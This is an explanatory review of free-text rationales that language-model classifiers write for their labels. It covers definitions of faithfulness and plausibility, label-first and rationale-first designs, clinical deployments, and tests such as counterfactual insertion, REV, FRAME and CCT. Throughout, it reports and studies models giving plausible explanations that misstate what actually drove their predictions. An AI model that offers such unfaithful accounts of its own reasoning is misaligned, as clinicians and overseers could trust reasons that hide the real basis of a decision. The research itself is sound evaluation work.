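# Free-text rationales from language models that classify text: faithfulness, accuracy and use in clinical settings

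## What is a free-text rationale, and when is it faithful?

Text classification sorts pieces of text into categories from a fixed list, such as good and bad news in what patients tell their doctors. *From outputs to insights*, a survey of the field by Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), formally defines the input as a sequence of words x = [x₁, …, x_l]. The classifier assigns it one or more labels y from the set {1, …, c}, where c is the number of categories. A free-text rationale is a statement in ordinary language, written by a model, of why an input received its label. It is faithful to the degree that it correctly reports what made the model give that label.

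Researchers mostly grade the labels with three scores. Accuracy is the share of inputs that receive the correct label. Macro-F1 is based on the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of inputs given a label that belong to that category, with recall, the share of inputs in the category that receive the label. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all categories, giving each equal weight. ROC-AUC, used for yes-or-no labels, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

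Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely. In *Sentiment Reasoning for Healthcare*, Nguyen, Le-Duc and colleagues (2024) sorted utterances from doctor–patient conversations into POSITIVE, NEUTRAL and NEGATIVE. Of the 2,183 items in their test set, 958 were NEUTRAL, so a program that always answered NEUTRAL would have an accuracy of 44 per cent but a macro-F1 of 0.20. None of the three scores measures anything about a rationale.

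### How a classifier comes to write reasons

A conventional classifier's final layer assigns a number to each category. A language model can instead write the label as a word. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the input and the tokens already written. After writing a label such as "NEGATIVE", the model can continue the same process to write a sentence about the label.

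*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) provided the data for training models to write free-text rationales. It added explanations to an existing collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words they thought essential and then wrote a reason for the label. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the worker's reason is that holding a stick requires hands.

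Camburu and colleagues wanted models to give reasons because classifiers often succeed by using shortcuts. They cite a program that told Christian from atheist posts with 94 per cent accuracy, largely from words in the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host". Their own sentence pairs had the same weakness. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and so could not do the task, still got 67 per cent of the labels right. Correct reasons are much harder to produce from shortcuts than correct labels. When they trained a model to write reasons from the second sentence alone, only about 7 of the first 100 were correct, compared with 66 correct labels from a matching model trained to write labels.

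Even so, a good rationale does not prove that the decision was good. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) points out that a large model trained to produce both labels and rationales could learn to do each well without using the same information for both. Camburu and colleagues' joint model labelled items about as accurately as a model without rationales (83.96 against 84.01 per cent). But when they checked the rationales for the correctly labelled items among the first 100 in the test set, they judged only 35 per cent correct.

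Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a model to explain its labels by changing only the text of its inputs and targets, not the architecture or training procedure. They put "explain" in front of the input and trained the model to write the label, then "explanation:", then the reason. For a hostile film review, the target might be "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". They warned that the model might just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

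A model can be fine-tuned or prompted to write rationales. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the model's parameters on examples of the wanted output. Here the examples are reasons that people wrote for correct labels, so the training rewards rationales that resemble human reasons. No step compares the rationale with the computation that produced the label. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and asks for a reason in the input. It needs no annotated rationales, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking for a reason can change the prediction. With either method, the model may write the label or the rationale first.

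An extractive rationale, by contrast, is a set of words or sentences copied from the input. It suits a negative film review, where the critical phrase can be copied. It fails when the reason is not in the text. Narang and colleagues give the example of a city government that denied protesters a permit "because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, which the sentence does not state.

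Free text can supply the missing step, but Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) warn in *FRAME* that its lack of constraint makes free-text rationales prone to hallucination (invented content). They also define a rationale as explaining the label the model predicted, whether or not that label is correct. A rationale for a wrong label can therefore be good if it shows where the model went wrong.

### One sentence and four properties

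Suppose that a classifier with Nguyen and colleagues' three labels receives the sentence "The swelling has gone down but the fever has not gone". It answers NEGATIVE and adds: "The patient still has a fever." A reader can ask four things about that rationale:

- whether it convinces people or resembles what a person would write (plausibility)
- whether the input text supports it (groundedness)
- whether it is true of the patient
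- whether it reports what made the model answer NEGATIVE (faithfulness)

The answers vary independently. The table assumes that the speaker has described the patient correctly.

| Rationale for NEGATIVE | What the model reacted to | Plausible | Grounded | True of the patient | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient still has a fever." | "the fever has not gone" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
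| "The patient still has a fever." | the word "but" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Swelling is mentioned, so the patient is getting worse." | the word "swelling" | not to a doctor | in part | no | yes |
| "The patient's temperature is 39 °C." | "the fever has not gone" | yes | no | perhaps | in part |

The top two rows contain the same words, so even an expert could not tell them apart by reading the rationale. The difference lies in the model and would show on other sentences. For example, a model that relies on "but" will tend to answer NEGATIVE to "The fever was high but it has gone", even though the sentence reports good news.

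The rationale about swelling is medically poor, because the swelling has gone down, which is an improvement. But it is the most useful of the four for deciding whether to rely on this classifier, because it shows that the classifier got the label right by luck. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson where a doctor sees flawed reasoning, and they want studies to collect the two groups' judgements separately.

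A rationale can be grounded in a text and still be false if the text itself is wrong. If speech recognition software turned "not" into "now" in an eleven-word transcript, the word error rate would be 9 per cent. A rationale reporting that the fever had gone would then be grounded in the transcript but false about the patient.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is older than current language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. It criticizes researchers for repeatedly conflating the two. To illustrate the harm, it describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation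 for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it carries legal weight and gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

Several common ways of checking explanations do not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure it, because a person who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Comparison with correct labels also fails, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. Explanations can even help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted content words, and their results would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached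 its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests that researchers were using:

- The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The prediction assumption holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently.

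Researchers mostly used these assumptions to build counterexamples and then declared a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive. An explanation is an approximation that leaves things out, so it will differ from what the model did on some inputs, and every method will eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one region of inputs but not another. In the fever example, a model might respond mainly to the lingering fever and slightly to "but". A rationale that mentions only the fever would then be incomplete, but still far more faithful than one that mentions only the swelling.

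They left the field the challenge of developing a formal measure of faithfulness and deciding when a method is "sufficiently faithful" for use.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the three assumptions hold for large language models. The same model can answer the same input differently between runs, and removing a comma can change the output. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed. These are good objections to particular tests, and some have practical remedies, such as repeating each run many times. They do not affect the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg had themselves declined to endorse the linearity assumption.

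### Why clinicians ask for reasons

Clinicians have to act on a prediction and answer for what they do. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians interviewed about a decision-support system for HIV care wanted to know why it had flagged a patient as high-risk so that they could decide whether and how to respond. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 9 of 20 clinicians said they would have more confidence in a recommendation that came with its rationale, especially if the recommendation was unfamiliar. The interviewees also thought a rationale could help them discuss the decision with the patient. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed acute-care staff, of whom 79 per cent agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while 47 per cent agreed that AI systems give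 reliable and accurate insights.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments for and against the view that clinicians need this. One argument against is that doctors can do without an explanation of each output if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. That is reasonable for tools with a long record, but less convincing for a single patient, for whom an accurate tool may be wrong.

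All these clinicians were discussing AI support in general, and they describe wanting faithful explanations. Nguyen and colleagues also offer rationales as a way for users to understand a model's reasoning, which works only if the rationales are faithful. But a plausible explanation may be enough to raise trust, even if it isn't faithful. A senior doctor quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said that a plausible explanation would be cause to rethink a decision. "The patient still has a fever" would have that effect whether the model had reacted to the fever or to the word "but".

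### No record of the true reasons

Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody has a list of the model's actual reasons. Human-written rationales are no substitute, since they record why a person would choose the label. The model's internal numbers contain the whole computation, but not in the form of reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that older methods of inspection are nearly impossible to use on current models because of their size and because many are proprietary. Anthropic acknowledged in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" (quoted in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026).

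Some researchers have tried to create ground truth for faithfulness by having experts label reasoning traces as faithful or unfaithful, or by building tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have taken. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, considers these attempts important but specific to their tasks, with no guarantee that the results apply to other models and settings.

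Every other test is indirect and checks for a consequence that a faithful rationale should have. Madsen and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* If a model names certain words as important for its prediction, it should not be able to make that prediction without them. For the fever sentence, deleting "the fever has not gone" should stop the model from predicting NEGATIVE. One could also check whether the rationale helps a reader guess the model's next label, or whether the same internal signals underlie both the label and the rationale.

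Neither outcome of such a test is conclusive. If the label changes after the deletion, the model may still have reacted only to the word "fever", in which case it would also answer NEGATIVE to "The fever has gone". If the label stays the same, the rationale may be unfaithful, or the leftover fragment, "The swelling has gone down but", may be so odd that the model's answer to it reveals little about its answer to the original sentence.

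Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, go further and argue that the existing tests measure self-consistency, the agreement of a model's outputs with one another, rather than faithfulness. A model could be self-consistent even if its inner workings were quite different from what it wrote. Sun's own experiments on step-by-step reasoning written before the answer give some support to this caution. Training a model to do better on one faithfulness measure did not consistently improve its results on the others, although one would expect it to if they all measured the same thing.

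## Can the rationale have influenced the label?

Each token depends only on the text before it, so a rationale can influence the label only if the system produces the rationale first. In the table, x is the input, y is the label, r is the rationale and q is a follow-up question. Each factor is the probability of one output given everything the system received when it produced that output.

| Arrangement | Factorisation | Can the rationale have affected the label? |
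|---|---|---|
| Label-first | p(y ∣ x) p(r ∣ x, y) | no |
| Second request after the answer | p(y ∣ x) p(r ∣ x, y, q) | no |
| Rationale-first | p(r ∣ x) p(y ∣ x, r) | yes, but it need not have |
| Pipeline | p(r ∣ x) p(y ∣ r) | yes, the label depends on nothing else |
| Two tasks sharing one model | p(y ∣ x) p(r ∣ x) | no |
| A different model writes the reason | p_A(y ∣ x) p_B(r ∣ x, y) | no |

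Whether the label or the rationale came first cannot be determined from the finished outputs alone, because any joint distribution of labels and rationales can be factored in either order. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) makes the same point about causes. Different causal structures can produce identical observations, but interventions can tell them apart. Here, an intervention would mean changing the rationale by hand and checking whether the label changes.

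### When the label comes first

A label-first model writes its label, such as NEGATIVE, before its rationale, so the rationale cannot change the label. The one exception is in systems that generate several complete outputs and keep the most probable one, which can discard a label because an improbable rationale follows it. Rationales in the training examples can also influence labels by changing the model's parameters, but that is separate from any effect of the rationale the reader is looking at. An experiment on dementia has compared training targets that put the label first with targets that put the rationale first.

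A rationale written after the label can still be faithful, just as an accident report written after the accident can name the right cause. While writing the rationale, a language model can draw on the internal states it computed from the input, including those that produced the label, though it does not have to. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on a related input, and an explanation can pass that test whether it comes before or after the label.

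Asking for the explanation in a second request, after the model has answered, works in the same way. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this layout for sentiment classification. The model labels a text and is then asked to explain the label. The researchers made training examples by estimating which word most influenced the prediction and putting that word into the explanation. They wanted to teach the model to report, after labelling a text, what had caused the label. The wording of the second request adds a risk, because "Why is this negative?" invites reasons for NEGATIVE however the model arrived at the label.

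### When the rationale comes first

*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) describes the rationale-first arrangement for step-by-step reasoning, in which the answer depends on the reasoning but also on the original question and instructions. The model can therefore produce a label without using its rationale. If p(y ∣ x, r) equals p(y ∣ x) for every rationale r, the rationale had no effect on the label even though it came first.

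A rationale that affects the label can still be unfaithful. In the fever example, suppose the word "but" makes the model likely to write about bad news. It writes "The patient still has a fever", and that sentence then settles the label as NEGATIVE. The rationale has influenced the label, and a different one might well have changed it. Yet a reader would not learn from the rationale that the word "but" started the process.

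Statisticians call a common cause of this kind a confounder. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* treats the instruction, the reasoning and the answer as three variables and uses interventions to test whether the instruction and the reasoning each affect the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds a fourth variable, the long stretch of thinking that reasoning models produce before the visible explanation. This thinking could shape both the explanation and the answer, and a reader who has only the explanation would not see it.

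Researchers can also reverse the order of the label and explanation and change nothing else. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) uses this design for questions about images. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) compared the pieces of evidence that models cited when the explanation came first and when it came last. The mean Jaccard index, the number of pieces in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.87. Models thus cited much the same evidence in either position, but this does not show whether the label depended on that evidence.

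### When the label depends on the rationale alone

In a pipeline, one model turns the input into a rationale, and a second model turns the rationale into a label without receiving the input. Researchers call such systems faithful by construction because the rationale contains everything that the second model used.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested how well this works with free text. They used T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, on e-SNLI and on two versions of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human explanations. CoS-E v1.0 offers three answers per question and v1.11 offers five. The table gives the percentage of labels that models trained on human rationales got right.

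| What the label model received | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and human rationale | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Human rationale alone | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Rationale from a model trained on labels and rationales | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| Rationale from a model trained on rationales only | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |

Even good human rationales were often not enough for the label model to predict the label without the input. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". Without the question, the model has to choose among "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" from the rationale alone. Leaving out the input made little difference on e-SNLI, probably because its annotators were told to write self-contained reasons.

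Machine-written rationales did worse, and did worst when the model that wrote them had never trained on labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a model cannot sensibly explain a label before deciding on one, so the first model in a pipeline has to predict a label implicitly. This also weakens the guarantee. If the first model reacts to "but" and writes a sentence about fever, the second model's label depends on that sentence, but the rationale does not explain the real decision, which took place in the first model.

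Alternatively, one model can write a rationale for every possible label, and a second model can then choose a label using both the input and the rationales. Wiegreffe and colleagues credit this design to Kumar and Talukdar. It solves the problem of explaining a label before it has been chosen, but it suits only tasks with a few fixed labels. The second model also sees the input, so it could choose a label without using the rationales.

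### Separate prompts and separate models in the clinic

A single model can also label and explain as two separate tasks, with neither task's output included in the other's input. The label and the rationale then share only the input text and the model's parameters.

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, built a system of this kind that reads a patient's notes before surgery and assigns a class from I (healthy) to V (the most severe in the study). They fine-tuned Llama-3, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on 17,143 cases, each paired with the class an anaesthesiologist had assigned. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the test set from 7.3 to 78.0 per cent. XGBoost, a conventional method that writes no rationales, reached 81.5 per cent.

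The training examples contained no rationales. The researchers obtained rationales by running the model with a longer prompt that repeated the classification task and asked for reasons, but they measured accuracy only with the short prompt. The rationales therefore come from a different run than the labels used to measure accuracy, and that run may have produced a different class. Nearly all of the model's skill at this task came from training on labels, and nothing in that training taught it to report how it used the notes.

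Two anaesthesiologists rated the rationales for 40 cases. They found no invented content in 86.25 per cent of ratings and judged the rationale consistent with the principles of the classification in 91.25 per cent. These are good results for groundedness and plausibility, but the raters did not see the predicted labels, so the results do not show that the rationales matched them.

A rationale might leave out information that influenced the label. In the same study, accuracy fell to 73.4 per cent when the researchers removed the anaesthesia plan from the input. Clinicians choose that plan partly according to the patient's risk, so the classifier may have been relying on a human judgement of what it was meant to predict. Chen, Ruan and colleagues describe their sample rationales as citing age, chronic illnesses, recent cardiac events and functional limitations, but do not list the plan among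 these factors. They acknowledge that such rationales can be plausible without being fully faithful, and that asking for them may change the decision. They still describe the explanations as transparent, which goes further than their evidence.

*SHIELD* (Alili, McKane and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with greater separation, for patients whose cancer has spread to the bones. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, RadBERT, sorts radiology reports into "No Referral", "Referral" and "Referral/High Risk". A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, then receives the report and the predicted class and writes the reasons, without access to RadBERT's internal states. RadBERT scores overlapping sections of the report, each up to 512 tokens long, and combines the results, whereas Llama receives the whole text.

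Llama also gets a different prompt for each class. For "No Referral", it is prompted for findings that support not referring the patient, and for "Referral/High Risk", for findings that suggest an emergency because a bone may break. The label thus determines which conclusion Llama has to support, and the prompt includes no option to reject the label. On the test set, the combined classifier wrongly marked 5 of 18 high-risk reports as ordinary referrals. For those reports, Llama would be prompted for reasons to refer the patient, with no mention of the danger of a fracture.

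Alili and colleagues wanted to know whether the rationales resembled clinicians' reasoning, and say they did not set out to explain RadBERT's internal workings. They compared 199 terms from Llama's explanations with 74 terms chosen by an orthopaedic expert, and only 13 appeared in both lists. A second comparison, based on similarity of meaning, found closer matches. However, it counted any score above 0.9 as a likely synonym, and gave "femoral head" and "femur" 0.944, although the femoral head is only one part of the femur. Both comparisons concern Llama's vocabulary, and their results would have been the same if RadBERT had reached its labels in some other way.

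### Testing the tie between label and rationale

When one model produces both the label and the rationale, researchers can at least check whether the two depend on the same things. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two such tests for T5 models that write the label and then the rationale.

The first, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If labels and rationales come from closely connected processes, they should break down at about the same level of noise. A rationale that stays good while the label fails, or the reverse, counts against a connection. The researchers measured labels by their accuracy and by how many changed. For rationales they used this score:

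rationale quality = accuracy with input and rationale − accuracy with input alone

Both accuracies come from separate models that try to predict the correct label. On CoS-E v1.0, labels and rationales remained good until the variance of the noise reached about 15, and both were much worse by 20. In the hamburger example, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason at a variance of 15. At 20, it gave no valid answer and wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other two datasets led to the same conclusion.

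This is fairly weak evidence. Enough noise will ruin any output, so even two unconnected processes could fail together when given the same noisy input. These models also produce the rationale after the label, so a nonsensical label alone may spoil the rationale.

The second test, feature importance agreement, examines individual words. It uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in an input word would change an output's score. The researchers computed one set of gradients for the label and another for the rationale. They then masked the 10, 20 or 30 per cent of words that mattered most to one output, retrained the model on the masked texts, and measured how much worse the other output became. They compared this with the effect of masking random words.

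Masking the words that mattered to the rationale reduced label accuracy more than masking random words, but less than masking the words that mattered to the label. Masking the words that mattered to the label also harmed the rationales more than random masking did. Both effects appeared on all three datasets. This is better evidence of a connection because it involves particular words and holds in both directions. But the label and the rationale can depend on the same word in different ways. For example, the label might depend only on the presence of the word "fever", while the rationale correctly states that the fever has not gone.

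### What REV and FRAME add

A rationale can fit its label perfectly and explain nothing. "The text is negative because it expresses something negative" is an example. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, designed a score that gives no credit for such sentences. They first combine the input and the label into an empty statement b, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". One evaluation model, g′, predicts the label from b. Another, g, predicts it from b and the rationale together. The score is:

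REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.5 and g gives it 0.9, REV is about 0.59 using natural logarithms. A score of zero means the rationale adds nothing to the empty statement, and a negative score means it makes the label less probable.

REV also compares the two orders. With T5-Large, label-first rationales scored higher than rationale-first ones on all four datasets. The averages were 0.584 against 0.560 on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, and 0.231 against 0.120 on CoS-E. Human judges who rated 230 ECQA examples also preferred the label-first pairs. So the rationales that fitted the label better were written after it and could not have influenced it. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because the rationale-first system wrote freely and then had to pick its label from a fixed list. Even so, a rationale's good fit with the label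 is not evidence that it influenced the label.

As noise increased, label-first models began to choose wrong labels and then write reasonable-sounding rationales for them, and REV stayed level up to a noise variance of about 20. The measure used by Wiegreffe and colleagues compares everything with the correct label, so it can give a low score to a rationale that fits the model's wrong label well. Some of the joint collapse in their noise test may therefore reflect wrong labels with matching rationales.

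REV has the opposite weakness, since a rationale can score well by making a good case for a wrong answer, and the score does not measure factual accuracy. Chen, Brahman and colleagues applied it to step-by-step reasoning from GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77 per cent of questions correctly and LaMDA 59 per cent, but LaMDA's reasoning had the higher average REV score, at 0.99 compared with 0.92.

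Chan and colleagues tested the measures themselves. *FRAME* covers measures of consistency, which compare how often a simulator (a separate model or a person) predicts the model's label with and without the rationale. A sound measure, they argue, should meet three conditions:

- It gives its highest score to a rationale that simply repeats the predicted label, since nothing could be more consistent with the label.
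- It reacts when the meaning of the rationale changes, and ignores changes of wording.
- It does not depend on how accurate the classifier is.

None of the existing measures met all three. On e-SNLI, the measure from Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the rationale that repeated the label an average score of −1.7 points, which would mean that stating the answer made it slightly harder to guess. Chan and colleagues attributed this to the simulators' pretraining on large collections of text, which let them predict many labels without the rationale. Their own version starts from an untrained simulator and scored the same rationale at 54.8. An untrained simulator has more room to improve, so the higher score is weak evidence by itself. The new measure's stability is more convincing. Its scores for correct and incorrect labels differed by 1.9 points on e-SNLI, compared with 20.2 for the older measure.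 On CoS-E, however, the older measure was much more sensitive to changes of meaning.

In the version with human simulators, the researchers shifted every letter by one place in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", to prevent people from using their knowledge of English. Five annotators learned the patterns from examples.

FRAME places a rationale that repeats the label at the top of its scale, whereas REV is designed to mark such a rationale down. Chan and colleagues recognise that repeating the label maximises consistency but reveals very little about how the model reached it. Other measures correct for rationales that give the label away. But all of these scores come from simulators or evaluation models, so using them to judge faithfulness assumes that those models reason like the classifier.

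Wiegreffe and colleagues call the tie between label and rationale necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It is necessary because a rationale unconnected to the process behind the label could be right only by luck. *SHIELD* shows why it is not sufficient. Its prompts tie every rationale to the predicted class, so a simulator could probably recover the class from the rationale, and REV might well detect useful new information in it. Yet if a random number generator replaced RadBERT and happened to produce the same class for the same report, Llama would receive the same prompt and give the same kind of reasons.

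## Do rationales name the inputs that change the prediction?

If adding a word to an input changes the model's label, a faithful rationale for the new label should mention that word. Researchers can test this by editing an input to make a counterfactual input, then checking whether the label changes and whether the new rationale mentions the edit. Suppose a classifier labels "The swelling has gone down but the fever has not gone" as NEGATIVE, and switches to NEUTRAL when a researcher inserts "slight" before "fever". If the new rationale mentions only the swelling, it leaves out the word that changed the label.

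### Inserting a word that changes the label

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a rationale mentions an inserted word that changes the prediction. In one example from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", with the rationale that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction". The new rationale, "A man is not a tall person", fails the test because it does not mention the colour.

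In symbols, f(x) is the label for input x, x′ is the same input with a set of words W inserted, and r′ is the rationale for x′. The rationale r′ is unfaithful if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and W ∩ r′ = ∅

A rationale passes if it contains at least one of the inserted words.

The researchers used two methods to look for insertions that would change the label. One inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and the other used an editing model trained to suggest insertions. Each method tried four positions per input, with four candidates at each. The classifiers were T5-Base models fine-tuned on human rationales from e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, where the model has to pick the sentence that violates common sense. The table gives the two methods' combined results in per cent. The ranges cover four arrangements, which used either one model or two and rationales that either did or did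 not depend on the label.

| Dataset | Items whose label changed | Of those, rationale omitted the insertion | Omissions as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67 | 49–58 | 31–37 |
| CoS-E | 57–67 | 82–88 | 49–59 |
| ComVE | 58–63 | 74–84 | 43–52 |

No arrangement was consistently the most faithful. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading the last column as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The column covers only rationales for edited inputs, and trying more insertions per item would probably reveal more failures.

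A search for the inserted word would miss a rationale that used a synonym for it. The researchers read the rationales for 100 test items per model, 800 in all, and found no paraphrases. A harder problem is that the inserted word may work indirectly, by making the model rely more on another part of the text, in which case a rationale that names that part would be partly right. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, but did not test this. They argue that the rationale should still mention the inserted word, because adding it changed the label. That is reasonable if the reader wants to know what would change the answer, but it requires more of a rationale than listing the words the model relied on directly.

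Random insertions also produce strange sentences, such as "A takeout person is in front of a brick wall". Later studies have tried to make the edits more natural. One group used a language model to select the most natural 20 per cent of insertions, but found in a follow-up that many of these were still very unnatural and kept only 5 per cent. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) had a GPT model write 20 insertions per input, with instructions meant to keep them coherent. Odd edits make it hard to estimate how often rationales fail on ordinary text. An individual failure is harder to dismiss, because the model still gave a reason that left out what had changed its answer.

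Atanasova and colleagues' other test turns the rationale into a new input. If the stated reasons were enough for the original label, the model should give that label again. In one case, a model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers gave it the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second. They found unfaithful rationales for 23 to 40 per cent of ComVE items but for less than 10 per cent of e-SNLI items. However, the rules for building the new inputs depend on the dataset. On e-SNLI they worked for fewer than half of the items, and the researchers could not devise any for CoS-E.

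### Counting how far the prediction moved

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out two flaws in the insertion test. A model could get a perfect score by copying out its whole input as the rationale, since the copy would always contain the inserted word. The test also counts only changes of label, so it counts a shift in a label's probability from 49 to 51 per cent but ignores a shift from 1 to 49 per cent.

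Their alternative, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), checks whether rationales mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. It measures influence by the total variation distance between the model's label probabilities before the insertion (P) and after it (Q):

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over all labels y

In one example, the text describes a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model has to judge the statement "The horses are scrawny". Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the text lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75.0 to 4.9 per cent and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6 to 94.4 per cent, while "entailment" stayed at 0.1 per cent. The distance between the two predictions is half of 0.701 + 0.708, or about 0.70. The rationale, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", mentioned the inserted word.

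The score is the correlation between these distances and the mentions. For insertion i, Iᵢ is the distance, and Mᵢ is 1 if the rationale contains the inserted word and 0 if it does not. Ī and M̄ are the averages:

CCT = Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)² × Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)²]

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that mentions reveal nothing about influence, at least not in a straight-line relationship.

Suppose four inserted words shift the probabilities by 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. The average shift is 0.23, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.1388. If the rationales mention the first two words, the numerator is 0.34 and the denominator is √0.1388, or 0.373, so the correlation is 0.91. If they mention the first and third words instead, the numerator is 0.14 and the correlation is 0.38. Both sets of rationales mention half of the words, and if only the shift of 0.50 changed the label,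 the original insertion test would give both a perfect score.

Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight language model, on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA. They included 20 examples with human rationales in each prompt. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Label-changing words not mentioned, label-first (%) | CCT, label-first | CCT, rationale-first |
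|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3 | 0.411 | 0.304 |
| ECQA | 24.1 | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| ComVE | 70.0 | 0.172 | 0.238 |

The ECQA rationales were the most faithful by the original test but the least faithful by the new one. They scored poorly on the new test because they tended to repeat large parts of the question, and so mentioned influential and uninfluential words about equally often. The model was imitating the human rationales for ECQA, which are long because the annotators had to refute the wrong answers as well as justify the right one. The examples in a prompt may therefore affect the score as much as the choice of model.

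Neither order was consistently better. The insertion tests check whether the rationale describes what drove the decision, which Siegel and colleagues call explanatory faithfulness, but not whether the decision depended on the rationale.

### Long rationales and larger models

A longer rationale mentions more words of every kind. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, using 75 models from 13 families. The open-weight models had between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers asked models trained to follow instructions for rationales of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

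They also simplified the correlation by recording only whether the label changed, so it doesn't need probabilities, which some companies do not provide. Across their experiments, the simplified score accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the original CCT. The insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues accounted for 9 per cent.

Both correlations give higher scores to short rationales when few insertions change the label. Only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed it for Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE. The made-up example below uses that rate, so 14 of 1,000 inserted words change the label. The last column assumes that half of the words change the label but keeps the rates at which rationales mention them the same.

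| Rationales | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Correlation | Correlation if half the words were influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 of 14 | 49 of 986 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Long | 13 of 14 | 296 of 986 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

Although neither kind of rationale has changed, the short ones rank higher in one case and the long ones in the other, because the ranking depends on which words the researchers happened to insert.

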